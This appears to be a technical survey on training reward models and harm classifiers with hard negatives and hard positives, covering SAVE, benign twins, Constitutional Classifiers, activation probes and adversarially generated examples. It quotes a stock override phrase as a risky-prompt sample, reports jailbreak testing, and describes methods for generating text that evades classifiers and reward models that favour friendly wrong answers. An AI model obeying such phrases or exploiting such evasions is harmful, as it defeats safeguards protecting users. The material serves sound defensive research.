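Reweighting adds no new responses to the reward model's training data. SAVE, introduced in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains the reward model on the current policy's responses and derives the labels from the reward model's own scores. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. Each training step goes as follows.

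1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Subtract the predicted average $V$ from each response's score $R$.
3. Drop responses whose score is too close to the average. At the start, the gap must be at least 1.1. The limit falls to zero by halfway through training, so after that the filter removes nothing.
4. Label the remaining responses good if they score above the average and bad if they score below it. Skip prompts that have only one kind.
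5. Train the reward model to raise the good responses above the average and lower the bad ones further below it.
6. Update the predicted average to match the new scores, then train the policy with the new reward model and repeat.

With $Y^+$ as the good responses and $Y^-$ as the bad ones, the loss in step 5 is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_+=-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{R(y')}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_-=-\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{R(y)}}$$

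Suppose the predicted average for the train question is 0.8. Early in training, SAVE would treat four of the answers from earlier examples like this:

| Answer | Score | Gap from average | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly answer giving "about 16:00" (wrong) | 2.4 | +1.6 | Good |
| Full answer giving 16:15 (correct) | 2.0 | +1.2 | Good |
| "Some time after four, probably. Check with the station." | 0.3 | −0.5 | Dropped |
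| Near miss giving 16:05 (wrong) | −0.5 | −1.3 | Bad |

The near miss gets the right label, but the friendly wrong answer gets the same label as the correct one.

Wang and colleagues started with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on human and AI preferences, and measured its average accuracy on six reward benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter policy |
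|---|---|
| None (original reward model) | 76.0% |
| More training on an existing preference dataset | 76.4% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |
| SAVE without the filter in step 3 | 76.6% |
| SAVE with a policy that never changes | 76.5% |
| Bradley–Terry pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses | 76.1% |
| The group's actual average in place of the predicted one | 68.6% |

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. The largest gain, from 80.0% to 82.3%, was on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. With a weaker, 3-billion-parameter policy, the average was only 76.7%. These differences are small. Switching to either of two other reinforcement learning algorithms reduced SAVE's result from 77.3% to 76.8% or 76.5%, so the apparent benefits of the filter and of a changing policy are about as large as the effect of the choice of algorithm.

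The policy results are stronger evidence because a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged them. On AlpacaEval 2, the 4-billion-parameter policy started with a length-adjusted win rate of 50.0%. Training it against the original reward model raised this to 51.7%, and training a fresh copy against the improved one raised it to 54.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, training against the original reward model lowered the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while training against the improved one raised it to 33.9%. Updating both models together took 29 hours, compared with 26 for updating the policy alone.

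### What such a loop can correct

SAVE's labels contain no new evidence about which answers are good. If one answer scores 3 above the average and another 3 below it, the loss is about 0.1, whether the higher-scoring answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues give a proof that ordinary policy training supplies harder examples for the reward model, but it assumes that this loss rises as the reward model's errors grow, which isn't true when the model is confidently wrong.

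The loss can still reduce some errors. The gradient with respect to a good response's score is its softmax share minus 1/k, where k is the number of good responses. If the four answers in the example were the whole group, the update would push the friendly wrong answer down by 0.03 and the correct answer up by 0.14. These pushes balance only when the two scores are equal, so the loss shrinks the wrong answer's lead but does not push the correct answer above it.

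SAVE makes the reward model's errors worse when they put a response on the wrong side of the average score. Suppose the reward model underrates times written in words and gives the correct answer "Quarter past four" a below-average score of −0.6. SAVE labels the answer bad and lowers its score further. It also raises the scores of wrong answers that already score above average.

A network also applies what it learns from one response to similar ones, so an isolated mistake can disappear. If the reward model scores 80% of answers with sound arithmetic above the average, training on them will probably pull up many of the other 20%. But if it scores 60% of correct answers that write the time in words below the average, training will probably pull the other 40% down as well. The loop can make a reward model more consistent, which helps on the kinds of response it usually scores correctly. This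 would explain a small gain for a reward model that was already good, and suggests that a poor one could get worse.

The ablations fit this account only partly. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses brought almost no gain, probably because this forces a preference even when both are equally good. In one example, the task is to name the topic of a passage, and the policy's answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" score 7.5 and 7.7. Bradley–Terry training would push these scores apart, but SAVE labels both answers good because they score above its predicted average of 5.4.

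The predicted average in that example is supposed to match the group's actual average. If the two answers are the highest- and lowest-scored in the group, as the comparison implies, the actual average lies between 7.5 and 7.7 and the prediction is about 2 points too low. SAVE avoids the false contrast here because of that error. The actual average always splits a group unless all the scores are identical, which may be why accuracy fell to 68.6% in that test. A more accurate prediction could therefore bring the false contrast back.

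Self-labelling also did badly when Ackermann and colleagues tested their own version of an earlier method, which samples new responses from the policy, adds synthetic preference labels and retrains the reward model. In three of four comparisons, the resulting policies did worse than those trained with a fixed reward model. On summarisation with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the method's win rate was 57.1%, with wide variation between runs, against 62.9% for the fixed reward model.

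### Labels from an outside check

A verifier can reverse the ranking of two answers, which self-labelling can't do. For example, a verifier that checks arrival times will mark a friendly answer as incorrect if it gives the wrong time. Li and colleagues first trained image-caption scorers on edited captions, then replaced the edits with the policy's own verified mistakes.

They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters and paired correct responses with wrong ones. They checked answers to questions against known answers, and checked captions with CHAIR, which detects objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. Of the 3,462 resulting pairs, only 1,038 were captions. The other 70% were answers to questions about images, many of them mathematical.

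The new scorer then chose the best of 16 captions for each image. Averaged over four tests, 32% of its choices mentioned an absent object, compared with 37% of the policy's normal captions, a reduction of 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). The 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on edited captions had done worse than the policy's normal output, at 40%. Perfect selection would have brought the figure below 10%, so most of the possible improvement remained.

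CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the test results, so the scorer may have learned what CHAIR penalises. The test wouldn't show whether the captions the scorer chose had more wrong colours or left out more of the scene. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate measure. To check that the gain carries over to other prompts, they trained a scorer without one of the two sets of captioning prompts. It still reduced mentions of absent objects on that set by 4.1 points.

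The new scorer ordered 61.5% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the main 2- and 8-billion-parameter scorers trained on edits. Its accuracy on the benchmark's hallucination pairs was 68.8%, down from 76.9% for the scorer it replaced, although it chose captions with fewer invented objects. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark contrasts responses from other models and that the new pairs cover only some of its categories.

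The drop isn't inevitable. A 4-billion-parameter scorer that started from the weights learned on edited captions scored 69.0% after training on 2,400 verified pairs, slightly above its previous 68.0%. Starting from scratch gave 61.6%. At 2 billion parameters, both starting points gave 61.5%. The larger scorer probably kept more of its earlier training because it had too few new pairs to move all the way to a new solution. Li and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks, so it may also have improved less at choosing captions.

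A repeat of the experiment used generated images, with an object detector as the verifier. The prompts specified objects, colours, counts and positions, and 76.5% of randomly chosen images passed. An 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on 3,000 verified pairs raised the pass rate by 5.4 points when choosing among twelve images, but the interval was wide, from 0.5 to 10.3. As before, the same verifier was used to label the training data and to test the results.

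Choosing better among samples did not lead to a clearly better policy. Li and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter policy with DPO on three sets of pairs of its own responses. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs, to 41.2% with random pairs, and to 39.0% with pairs chosen by the 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on edits. Absent objects as a share of all objects mentioned fell most with verified pairs, from 8.3% to 7.3%, compared with 8.2% for random pairs. They ran only one round, so the effect of repeating the loop is unknown.

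### Whether negatives have to be on-policy

Sampling and labelling new responses throughout training is expensive, and stored responses from other models may sometimes be good enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three policies with DPO, using the same prompts and the same preference model to label all the pairs. These are the changes in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

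| Policy before training | On-policy pairs | Stored pairs from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr 7B after one round on stored pairs | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | −1.6 | +0.2 |

The researchers propose that a weak policy first needs varied responses, because its own samples rarely include a good one, and that once it can write good responses, it gains more from comparisons among high-quality ones. To separate the effect of a response's quality from the effect of which model wrote it, they trained Zephyr on Llama-3's responses, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. Training on Llama-3's responses raised the win rate by only 5.4 points at the start, but by 8.6 points after a round on stored pairs. The 8.6-point gain was much larger than the gain from a second round on stored pairs, but smaller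 than the gain from Zephyr's own responses.

Sun and colleagues also give a rule for when to switch to on-policy pairs. A preference model compares the policy's responses with the stored ones, and the developer switches once the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons. The rule picked the better data in eight of nine tests across the three policies.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue more firmly for on-policy data. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual policy, with DPO on pairs of its own responses, then repeated the training with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The average benchmark gain over seven languages was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the other model's. They conclude that which model wrote the responses matters more than how good the responses are. But the difference is small, and the other model was much smaller than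 EuroLLM-9B, so a stronger outside model would be a fairer test.

They also tried generating new responses throughout training and scoring them with a fixed reward model. On Danish tasks, the resulting policy scored within 0.2 points of the untrained policy, while training on pairs collected once at the start raised the score by about 0.6. They attribute this to a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. Other explanations are possible, because the experiment covered one language and used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

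Both papers trained policies, not separate reward models. A policy learns to write the responses it trains on, so it can gain from good responses that it would rarely produce itself. A reward model only has to rank the responses it receives, which come from the policy in use. On-policy negatives therefore seem more important for reward models, but there is little direct evidence. In SAVE, letting the policy change raised the reward model's accuracy by 0.8 points with the stronger policy and 0.3 with the weaker one. *Chasing the Tail* reports that adding 5,000 off-policy responses to 5,000 on-policy ones did not make a Bradley–Terry reward model better at guiding the policy. Other teams have trained good reward models on off-policy responses, but with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

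## Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

For a harm classifier, the hard negatives are harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to spot a fake text from a bank. Developers collect hard negatives for reward models by sampling the policy's answers. That doesn't work for prompts, which users write, so developers usually have a language model generate them.

### The keyword shortcut

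If the training data contains only harmful prompts and everyday conversation, a classifier can separate the two by vocabulary (the keyword shortcut). It then blocks prompts from fraud victims, journalists and security staff, who use the same words as criminals.

A benign twin is a harmless prompt with the same topic and vocabulary as a harmful one but a different purpose. Suppose a linear classifier uses two features of a prompt: whether it mentions PINs and whether it asks for help with stealing. The classifier adds the weights of the features present to a constant of −4, and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability of harm.

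| Prompt | Mentions PINs | Asks for help with stealing | Harm probability, trained without twins (weights 4 and 4) | Harm probability, trained with twins (weights 0 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a text that looks like it comes from my bank, so that people send me their PINs." | Yes | Yes | 98% | 98% |
| "What does the law say about texts that look like they come from a bank and ask for PINs?" | Yes | No | 50% | 2% |
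| "How long should I boil an egg?" | No | No | 2% | 2% |

Without the twin, the two features always occur together, so the training data can't show which one matters. The table assumes they have equal weights. A real network probably detects a word more easily than a purpose, and with a weight of 7 on the word and 1 on the purpose, it would give the legal question a harm probability of 95%. If the twin were then added to the training data, its loss would be 3.0, compared with 0.02 for the question about eggs. Training can remove this loss only by moving weight from the word to the purpose.

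Training a harm classifier on harmful prompts and benign ones that share a word teaches it to ignore that word. Binary cross-entropy computes the loss on each text separately, so any weight the classifier puts on the shared word increases the total loss. Matched pairs don't teach a reward model to ignore a feature that both responses share, because its loss depends only on the difference between their scores, and the feature's effect cancels out.

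### Counterfactual pairs

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton introduced such pairs in 2020 as counterfactually augmented data. They revised documents to reverse the correct label while keeping most of the text, for example by changing "a gripping film" to "a dull film" in a review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a harm classifier, recounts that classifiers trained on either the originals or the revised versions failed on the other set. Also in 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues used similar small edits to build contrast sets, which group a test example with slightly changed versions that have a different label. These sets show whether a model has put the boundary between labels in the right place.

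Counterfactual pairs don't always help on new data. Later in 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman found that models trained on such pairs for a reasoning task generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust. Nitish Joshi and He He argued in 2022 that the edits were too uniform, so a model learns the features the editors changed and may neglect others that matter just as much. If the benign prompt in every pair in a fraud dataset began with "What does the law say about", a classifier could learn that phrase as a sign of safety and still block a user who asks how to spot a fake text.

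A prompt shows only the user's stated purpose. The request "Write a text that looks like it comes from a bank, for my fraud-awareness course" may be honest, but the result would work just as well for theft. Useful benign prompts therefore differ from their harmful counterparts in the content requested, not only in the reason given.

### Written rules for both sides

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used generated examples on both sides of the boundary in Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025. The system protects a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, and it concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers built it in these steps:

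1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content that are harmful and the related kinds that are harmless, such as ordinary chemistry teaching.
2. Have a language model write prompts and responses of each kind.
3. Augment them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Add a fixed pool of benign prompts written by contractors, to reduce false positives.
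5. Train one classifier on prompts and another on responses.

In Anthropic's test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the share blocked rose from 14% without the classifiers to more than 95% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by about 23%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the successor alongside the live system without letting it block anything. They report that it would have refused 0.05% of a month's production traffic, or one request in 2,000. They measured robustness mainly by how often paid testers found a serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That rate can't be compared directly with the earlier blocked share.

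| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150 |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 28 |
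| Final system, an activation probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 |

### Data or architecture?

About 93% of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% had already happened in the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, which refused 0.073%. They set that system's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A different threshold or different traffic could explain much of the change, so the fall can't be credited to better boundary data.

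The next drop in refusals, from 0.073% to 0.038%, is easier to explain because it came from a change in architecture, without new training data. Cunningham and colleagues had the existing prompt classifier read the response in context as well, with no special training. The later systems used newer base models, but their training data came from the same kind of synthetic pipeline. The developers list generating examples aimed at "the intended decision boundary" among their ideas for future work, which suggests that they still saw room to improve the data.

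The robustness figures are too uncertain to rank the newer systems. Even if the final system were exactly as weak as the single classifier in the second row, testers would have found at most one weakness about 48% of the time.

The probe's training loss contains a form of hard negative mining within each text. A probe produces a score at every token, but the label covers the whole exchange. Let $\bar z_t$ be the probe's raw output averaged over the 16 tokens up to position $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the binary cross-entropy at that position. The loss is

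$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ was 1. Suppose a harmless chemistry answer has outputs of 2, −1 and −3 at three positions. The suspicious-looking position gets 95% of the weight, and the loss is 2.0, compared with 0.8 for a plain average. In a harmful exchange, the same weighting lets the probe treat a harmless opening as harmless, because positions with low outputs count for little.

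In tests, both this weighting and averaging over tokens made attacks less successful, but training on more than a quarter of the dataset did not improve the probe. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded. The probe and the separate classifiers all had a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, so an average over general conversation can hide errors on the prompts closest to the boundary between benign and harmful.

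### One benign twin for every kind of harm

Astroware AI applied the idea of a constitution to a much wider range of harms in HaloGuard, an open input guard released in July 2026. Its rules cover 29 harmful areas, such as fraud and violence, and 17 ordinary ones, such as cooking and programming. The developers divided these areas into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with legitimate uses and the uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For violence, the legitimate uses include business talk such as "crush the competition".

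A language model then wrote a harmful prompt and its benign twin in a single step, imitating the length and tone of a real user's prompt. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible, but approaches it from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and crime detection. The software that builds the dataset stops with an error if any harmful subcategory lacks a twin, though individual harmful examples may not have one.

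The developers applied the same role-play framings, code blocks and other wrappers to harmful and benign prompts, so that the classifier couldn't use the wrappers as a new shortcut for predicting the label. They also kept each harmful prompt and its benign twin, with all their translations and variants, in the same data split. Otherwise a harmful prompt could be in the training set and its twin in the test set, and the classifier's score might reflect familiarity with the topic.

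Each benign twin is based on four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar facts, and its author takes the viewpoint of a scholar or defender. If the finished prompts keep these features, a classifier could learn to treat a formal tone and legal references as signs that a prompt is benign. An attacker could then add both to a harmful request, while a worried user who writes in fragments would not benefit.

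The complete dataset has about 1.26 million examples. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular kind of harm, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes both harmless groups because they address different kinds of false positive. Twins address boundary false positives, which are blocked prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about fraud law. The ordinary prompts address baseline false positives, which are nowhere near a boundary but may be blocked for odd formatting or an aggressive tone.

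The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard averaged about 92, but its published false positive rate is 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another, so it is unclear whether it flags fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one.

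These are Astroware AI's own results, and they don't isolate the effect of the pairs. The company did not report a model trained on the same data without the twins, or with ordinary harmless prompts in their place. The gain could also come from the finer categories, the realistic style or the amount of data. Some of it may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Astroware AI used the training portions of WildGuard and ToxicChat as style references and as hard examples, and HaloGuard's largest leads over the best competitor, 7.0 and 7.9 points, were on the test portions of those two datasets. Familiarity doesn't guarantee a lead, though, since HaloGuard scored 4.7 points below the best competitor on the Aegis benchmark, whose training data the company also used.

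HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own rules. They judged that 77% of the missed harms were benchmark mistakes, such as labelling "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, but that only 3% of the false positives were. Most of the harmless prompts that HaloGuard blocked were therefore real errors under those rules, even with a twin for every kind of harm. The main results are for English, and the model blocks far more harmless prompts in some other languages.

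### How much of each kind of negative

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard for agents that also learns from pairs of risky and benign prompts. In one pair, the risky prompt tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and act without restrictions, while the benign one asks it to ignore the user's previous question because the user wants to change the subject. Seventy-four open language models wrote the pairs, which makes any single model's style a less useful clue to the label. A different model then labelled each prompt, and the developers discarded any whose label differed from the intended one. A larger model repeated the check.

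The guard has a language model at its core and a small classifier, called a head, for each area of risk. The developers trained each head on three kinds of negative:

- Hard negatives are the benign members of the pairs for that area.
- Cross-domain negatives are harmful prompts from other areas. They are negatives only for this head, which has to recognise its own kind of risk.
- General negatives are benign prompts from the rest of the data.

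The number of hard negatives can't exceed the number of positives, and all the negatives together can't exceed three times that number. The other two kinds share the remaining places equally, as far as supplies allow. With 1,000 positives and 400 hard negatives, for example, there is room for 1,300 of each. The resulting mixtures differ widely between heads, and from HaloGuard's:

| Training set | Harmful (for this classifier) | Benign and close to the boundary | Harmful in another way | General benign |
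|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 35% | 48% | – | 17% |
| SingGuard, prompt injection | 26% | 22% | 24% | 28% |
| SingGuard, malicious code | 27% | 8% | 29% | 36% |
| SingGuard, hazardous responses | 40% | 40% | 2% | 17% |

The cap on the ratio of negatives to positives affects the threshold as well as the boundary. Training with three negatives per positive instead of one divides the odds of harm that an ideal classifier would assign by three. A text that would have scored 50% then scores 25%, so a guard with a fixed threshold of 50% no longer flags it.

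Ant Group's experiments don't compare different mixtures, so they can't show whether the caps are well chosen. They do show how much results on generated hard negatives can differ from results on other data. The published precision and recall of the largest model's heads imply a false positive rate of about 5% on the developers' own test of user prompts, but 37% on a test adapted from five public collections of agent attacks. The second test is unusually hard because the developers chose source texts that seemed risky. A vote of seven models later labelled about a third of the extracted and translated texts benign, and some of those labels are probably doubtful.

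In another experiment, the developers trained heads on the same data but attached them to Llama Guard 3, an existing guard that they left unchanged. The heads raised recall on risky prompts from 53% to 94%, but the implied false positive rate also rose, from about 2% to 23%. With heads trained on the same data, the rate was about 5% on SingGuard's own core model, which had already learned from the pairs. Good negatives apparently help a small head only if the model beneath it represents the difference between the prompts. *SingGuard-NSFA* also warns that results on the two tests its own team built may be inflated.

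### Checking the borderline cases

The closer a benign prompt is to the boundary, the harder it is to label. A model asked for a borderline harmless prompt may write a harmful one, which then becomes a mislabelled negative. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) deals with this by having language models argue about each label. It trains a classifier for a single rule, such as a ban on giving health advice, from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples.

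1. A language model lists the respects in which cases can vary, and several possibilities for each.
2. It picks one possibility and a label at random, then writes a borderline case that should have that label.
3. An advocate, which is another copy of the model, defends the label and never changes its position.
4. Two judges give their own verdicts, and can revise them after reading the arguments.
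5. If both judges agree with the label within two rounds, the case joins the training data. Otherwise the first model rewrites it using their objections, and discards it after a fixed number of failures.

One prompt was a question about what a vaccine adjuvant is. The answer explained how these ingredients strengthen the immune response, and its intended label was "no health advice". One judge at first called it advice because it dealt with health, but changed its verdict after the others pointed out that the answer didn't recommend anything. The mistake resembles the keyword shortcut, and the debate corrected it before it reached the training data.

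Mazza and Levi compared the debate with no check and with a single model that criticised and rewrote its own cases. On a test labelled by people, the classifier's accuracy was 85% with the debate, 58% with no check and 53% with the single model. On generated test cases, it was 99% with the debate and 65% with either alternative. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone tends to confirm its first judgement, much as a reward model does when it labels its own training data.

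The debate removes wrong labels, but it also rewrites cases and drops those on which the judges can't agree, so some of the benefit may come from clearer examples. The remaining cases could share an error because GPT-5-mini filled every role in the debate. Even so, a smaller model trained on 1,000 of the checked cases agreed with the human labels on health advice 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5-mini itself. On the other three rules, the two models differed by at most 2 percentage points.

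Variety mattered as well as correct labels. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose quickly as they added more possibilities from the first step, then levelled off.

### Error rates on hard negatives

A single false positive rate mixes borderline prompts with ordinary ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a separate rate for each in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained activation probes on the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts collected one set of short hard negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. A second set contains generated conversations about security that seem to build toward an attack but never become malicious.

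| Classifier | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Hard-negative conversations flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
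| Gemini 2.5 Pro with written instructions | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The selected probe flagged short hard negatives almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless prompts are security questions of this kind. The overall false positive rate would be only 0.8%, but 16% of the false positives would fall on that 2% of prompts. The people affected would mostly be students and professionals with a legitimate interest in security.

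At the same rate of missed attacks, the selected probe flagged about half as many short hard negatives as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on hard negatives may have helped the probe, since Flash had only instructions. But the two differ in many other ways, and no probe was trained without hard negatives, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that training. The figures for conversations are especially uncertain because the test set seems to have had only 61 of them, of which the selected probe would have flagged seven and Flash twelve.

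Kramár and colleagues accept some of these errors deliberately. Their overall measure of error weights a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative, and a missed attack 2.5 times as heavily. They reason that real attacks are rare and that a guard must almost never interrupt ordinary users. They set the thresholds using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, with no hard negatives. A service for security professionals would need a different balance, and a different threshold on the same probe could suit those users better.

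### Many negatives and few positives

Developers usually have plenty of harmless text but may have few confirmed examples of a rare harm. They could train on all the negatives, or on only as many negatives as positives to keep the classes balanced. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the two approaches on spam emails and on dishonest answers by a language model. They used 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty, and for most of the probes they weighted the loss so that the negatives would not dominate training.

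With one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple calculation suggests why. Some probes compare the average activation of the positives with that of the negatives. If every example has the same amount of noise $\sigma^2$ in a given direction, the noise in the difference between the averages is

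$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is $0.40\,\sigma^2$, and with 1,750 negatives it falls to $0.20\,\sigma^2$. With 100 positives, the extra negatives reduce it only from $0.02\,\sigma^2$ to $0.01\,\sigma^2$, which makes little difference because the estimate is already accurate. No number of negatives can remove the noise from the positives.

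Generating extra positives also had a limit. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write new spam emails from the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse, probably because they began to detect the language model's style.

The extra negatives were ordinary emails and honest answers, not hard negatives, so they could make the probe's estimate of normal text more precise without teaching it about benign text that resembles the positives. They also came from the same source as the rest of the training data. On phone text messages, spam probes trained on one to ten positives and all the negatives caught 3.1 percentage points less spam at a 1% false positive rate than probes trained on balanced data.

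## Harmful prompts that a classifier misses

Developers need hard positives, which are harmful examples that the classifier misses, to teach it to recognise harm that looks harmless. Training on extra harmless text does little to help. Hard positives are difficult to collect because real attacks are rare and the classifier doesn't flag the ones it misses. Developers therefore have a person or a language model write harmful text that gets past the classifier, and then train the classifier on it.

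### People as the adversary

The early loops relied on people. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. They collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier with them, and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

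The control set contained 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages, which relied more on negation, figurative language and world knowledge. On a test set of adversarial messages and friendly chat, a classifier trained on the control messages had an F1 score of 42, and one trained on adversarial messages scored 68.

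A year later, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had 20 trained annotators write about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds. The annotators tried to write both hateful entries that the classifier would miss and harmless ones that it would flag. From the second round on, half of the entries were existing ones edited just enough to reverse their labels.

| Round | Offensive messages that passed (Dinan and colleagues) | Hateful entries missed (Vidgen and colleagues) | Harmless entries flagged (Vidgen and colleagues) | All entries misclassified (Vidgen and colleagues) |
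|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | – | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

In the second project, the share of hateful entries that the classifier missed stopped falling after round 2, and the later improvement came from harmless entries. The classifier may still have improved at detecting hate, because the annotators became more skilled and began to base their entries on real hateful posts.

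Dinan and colleagues also ran a fourth round in which workers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next message. The classifier had been retrained three times by then, but 77% of the messages got past it, slightly more than in the first round. One worker answered someone who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context.

### Steering a language model with the classifier

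Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, replaced the human writers with GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. They showed it example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either harmless or hateful without slurs, and had it write more of the same kind. For about 14,000 of the 274,000 resulting statements, they also used a hate classifier, HateBERT, to influence the choice of each word $w$. The search favours words with a high value of

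$$\lambda_L\log p_{LM}(w\mid\text{text so far})+\lambda_C\log p_{CLF}(\text{text so far},w)$$

Both weights were 0.5. $p_{LM}$ is the language model's probability for the word, and $p_{CLF}$ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label. After hateful examples, the wrong label is "harmless", so the search looks for hard positives. After harmless examples, it is "hateful", so the search looks for hard negatives. REFORM later used a similar search against reward models.

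In a comparison on 125 prompts, 26.4% of the steered statements fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of the unsteered ones. But of the statements meant to be hateful, people judged only 40.3% of the steered ones hateful, compared with 67.7% of the unsteered ones. The classifier term rewards text that looks harmless to the classifier, and the simplest way to earn that reward is to generate text that really is harmless. The training labels came from the prompts, so more than half of the steered "hateful" statements may be mislabelled.

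Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned two classifiers on steered text and, separately, on an equal amount of unsteered text, and tested them on three collections of human writing. The area under the curve, averaged over the six results, rose from 0.56 before fine-tuning to 0.61 with either kind of text. On a test of ToxiGen's own statements, fine-tuning on steered text gave a higher score than fine-tuning on unsteered text, by 0.05 for one classifier and 0.02 for the other.

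### Training the generator

Reinforcement learning lets the generator itself learn what the classifier gets wrong. Ilin and colleagues, whose loss-based selection rule was described earlier, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator according to the classifier's loss on each prompt it wrote:

$$R_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},\qquad r_i=-\log p(\text{intended label}\mid\text{prompt}_i)$$

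The mean and standard deviation are those of the current batch. After this training, the generator wrote 10,000 new prompts, and Ilin and colleagues trained the classifier on them.

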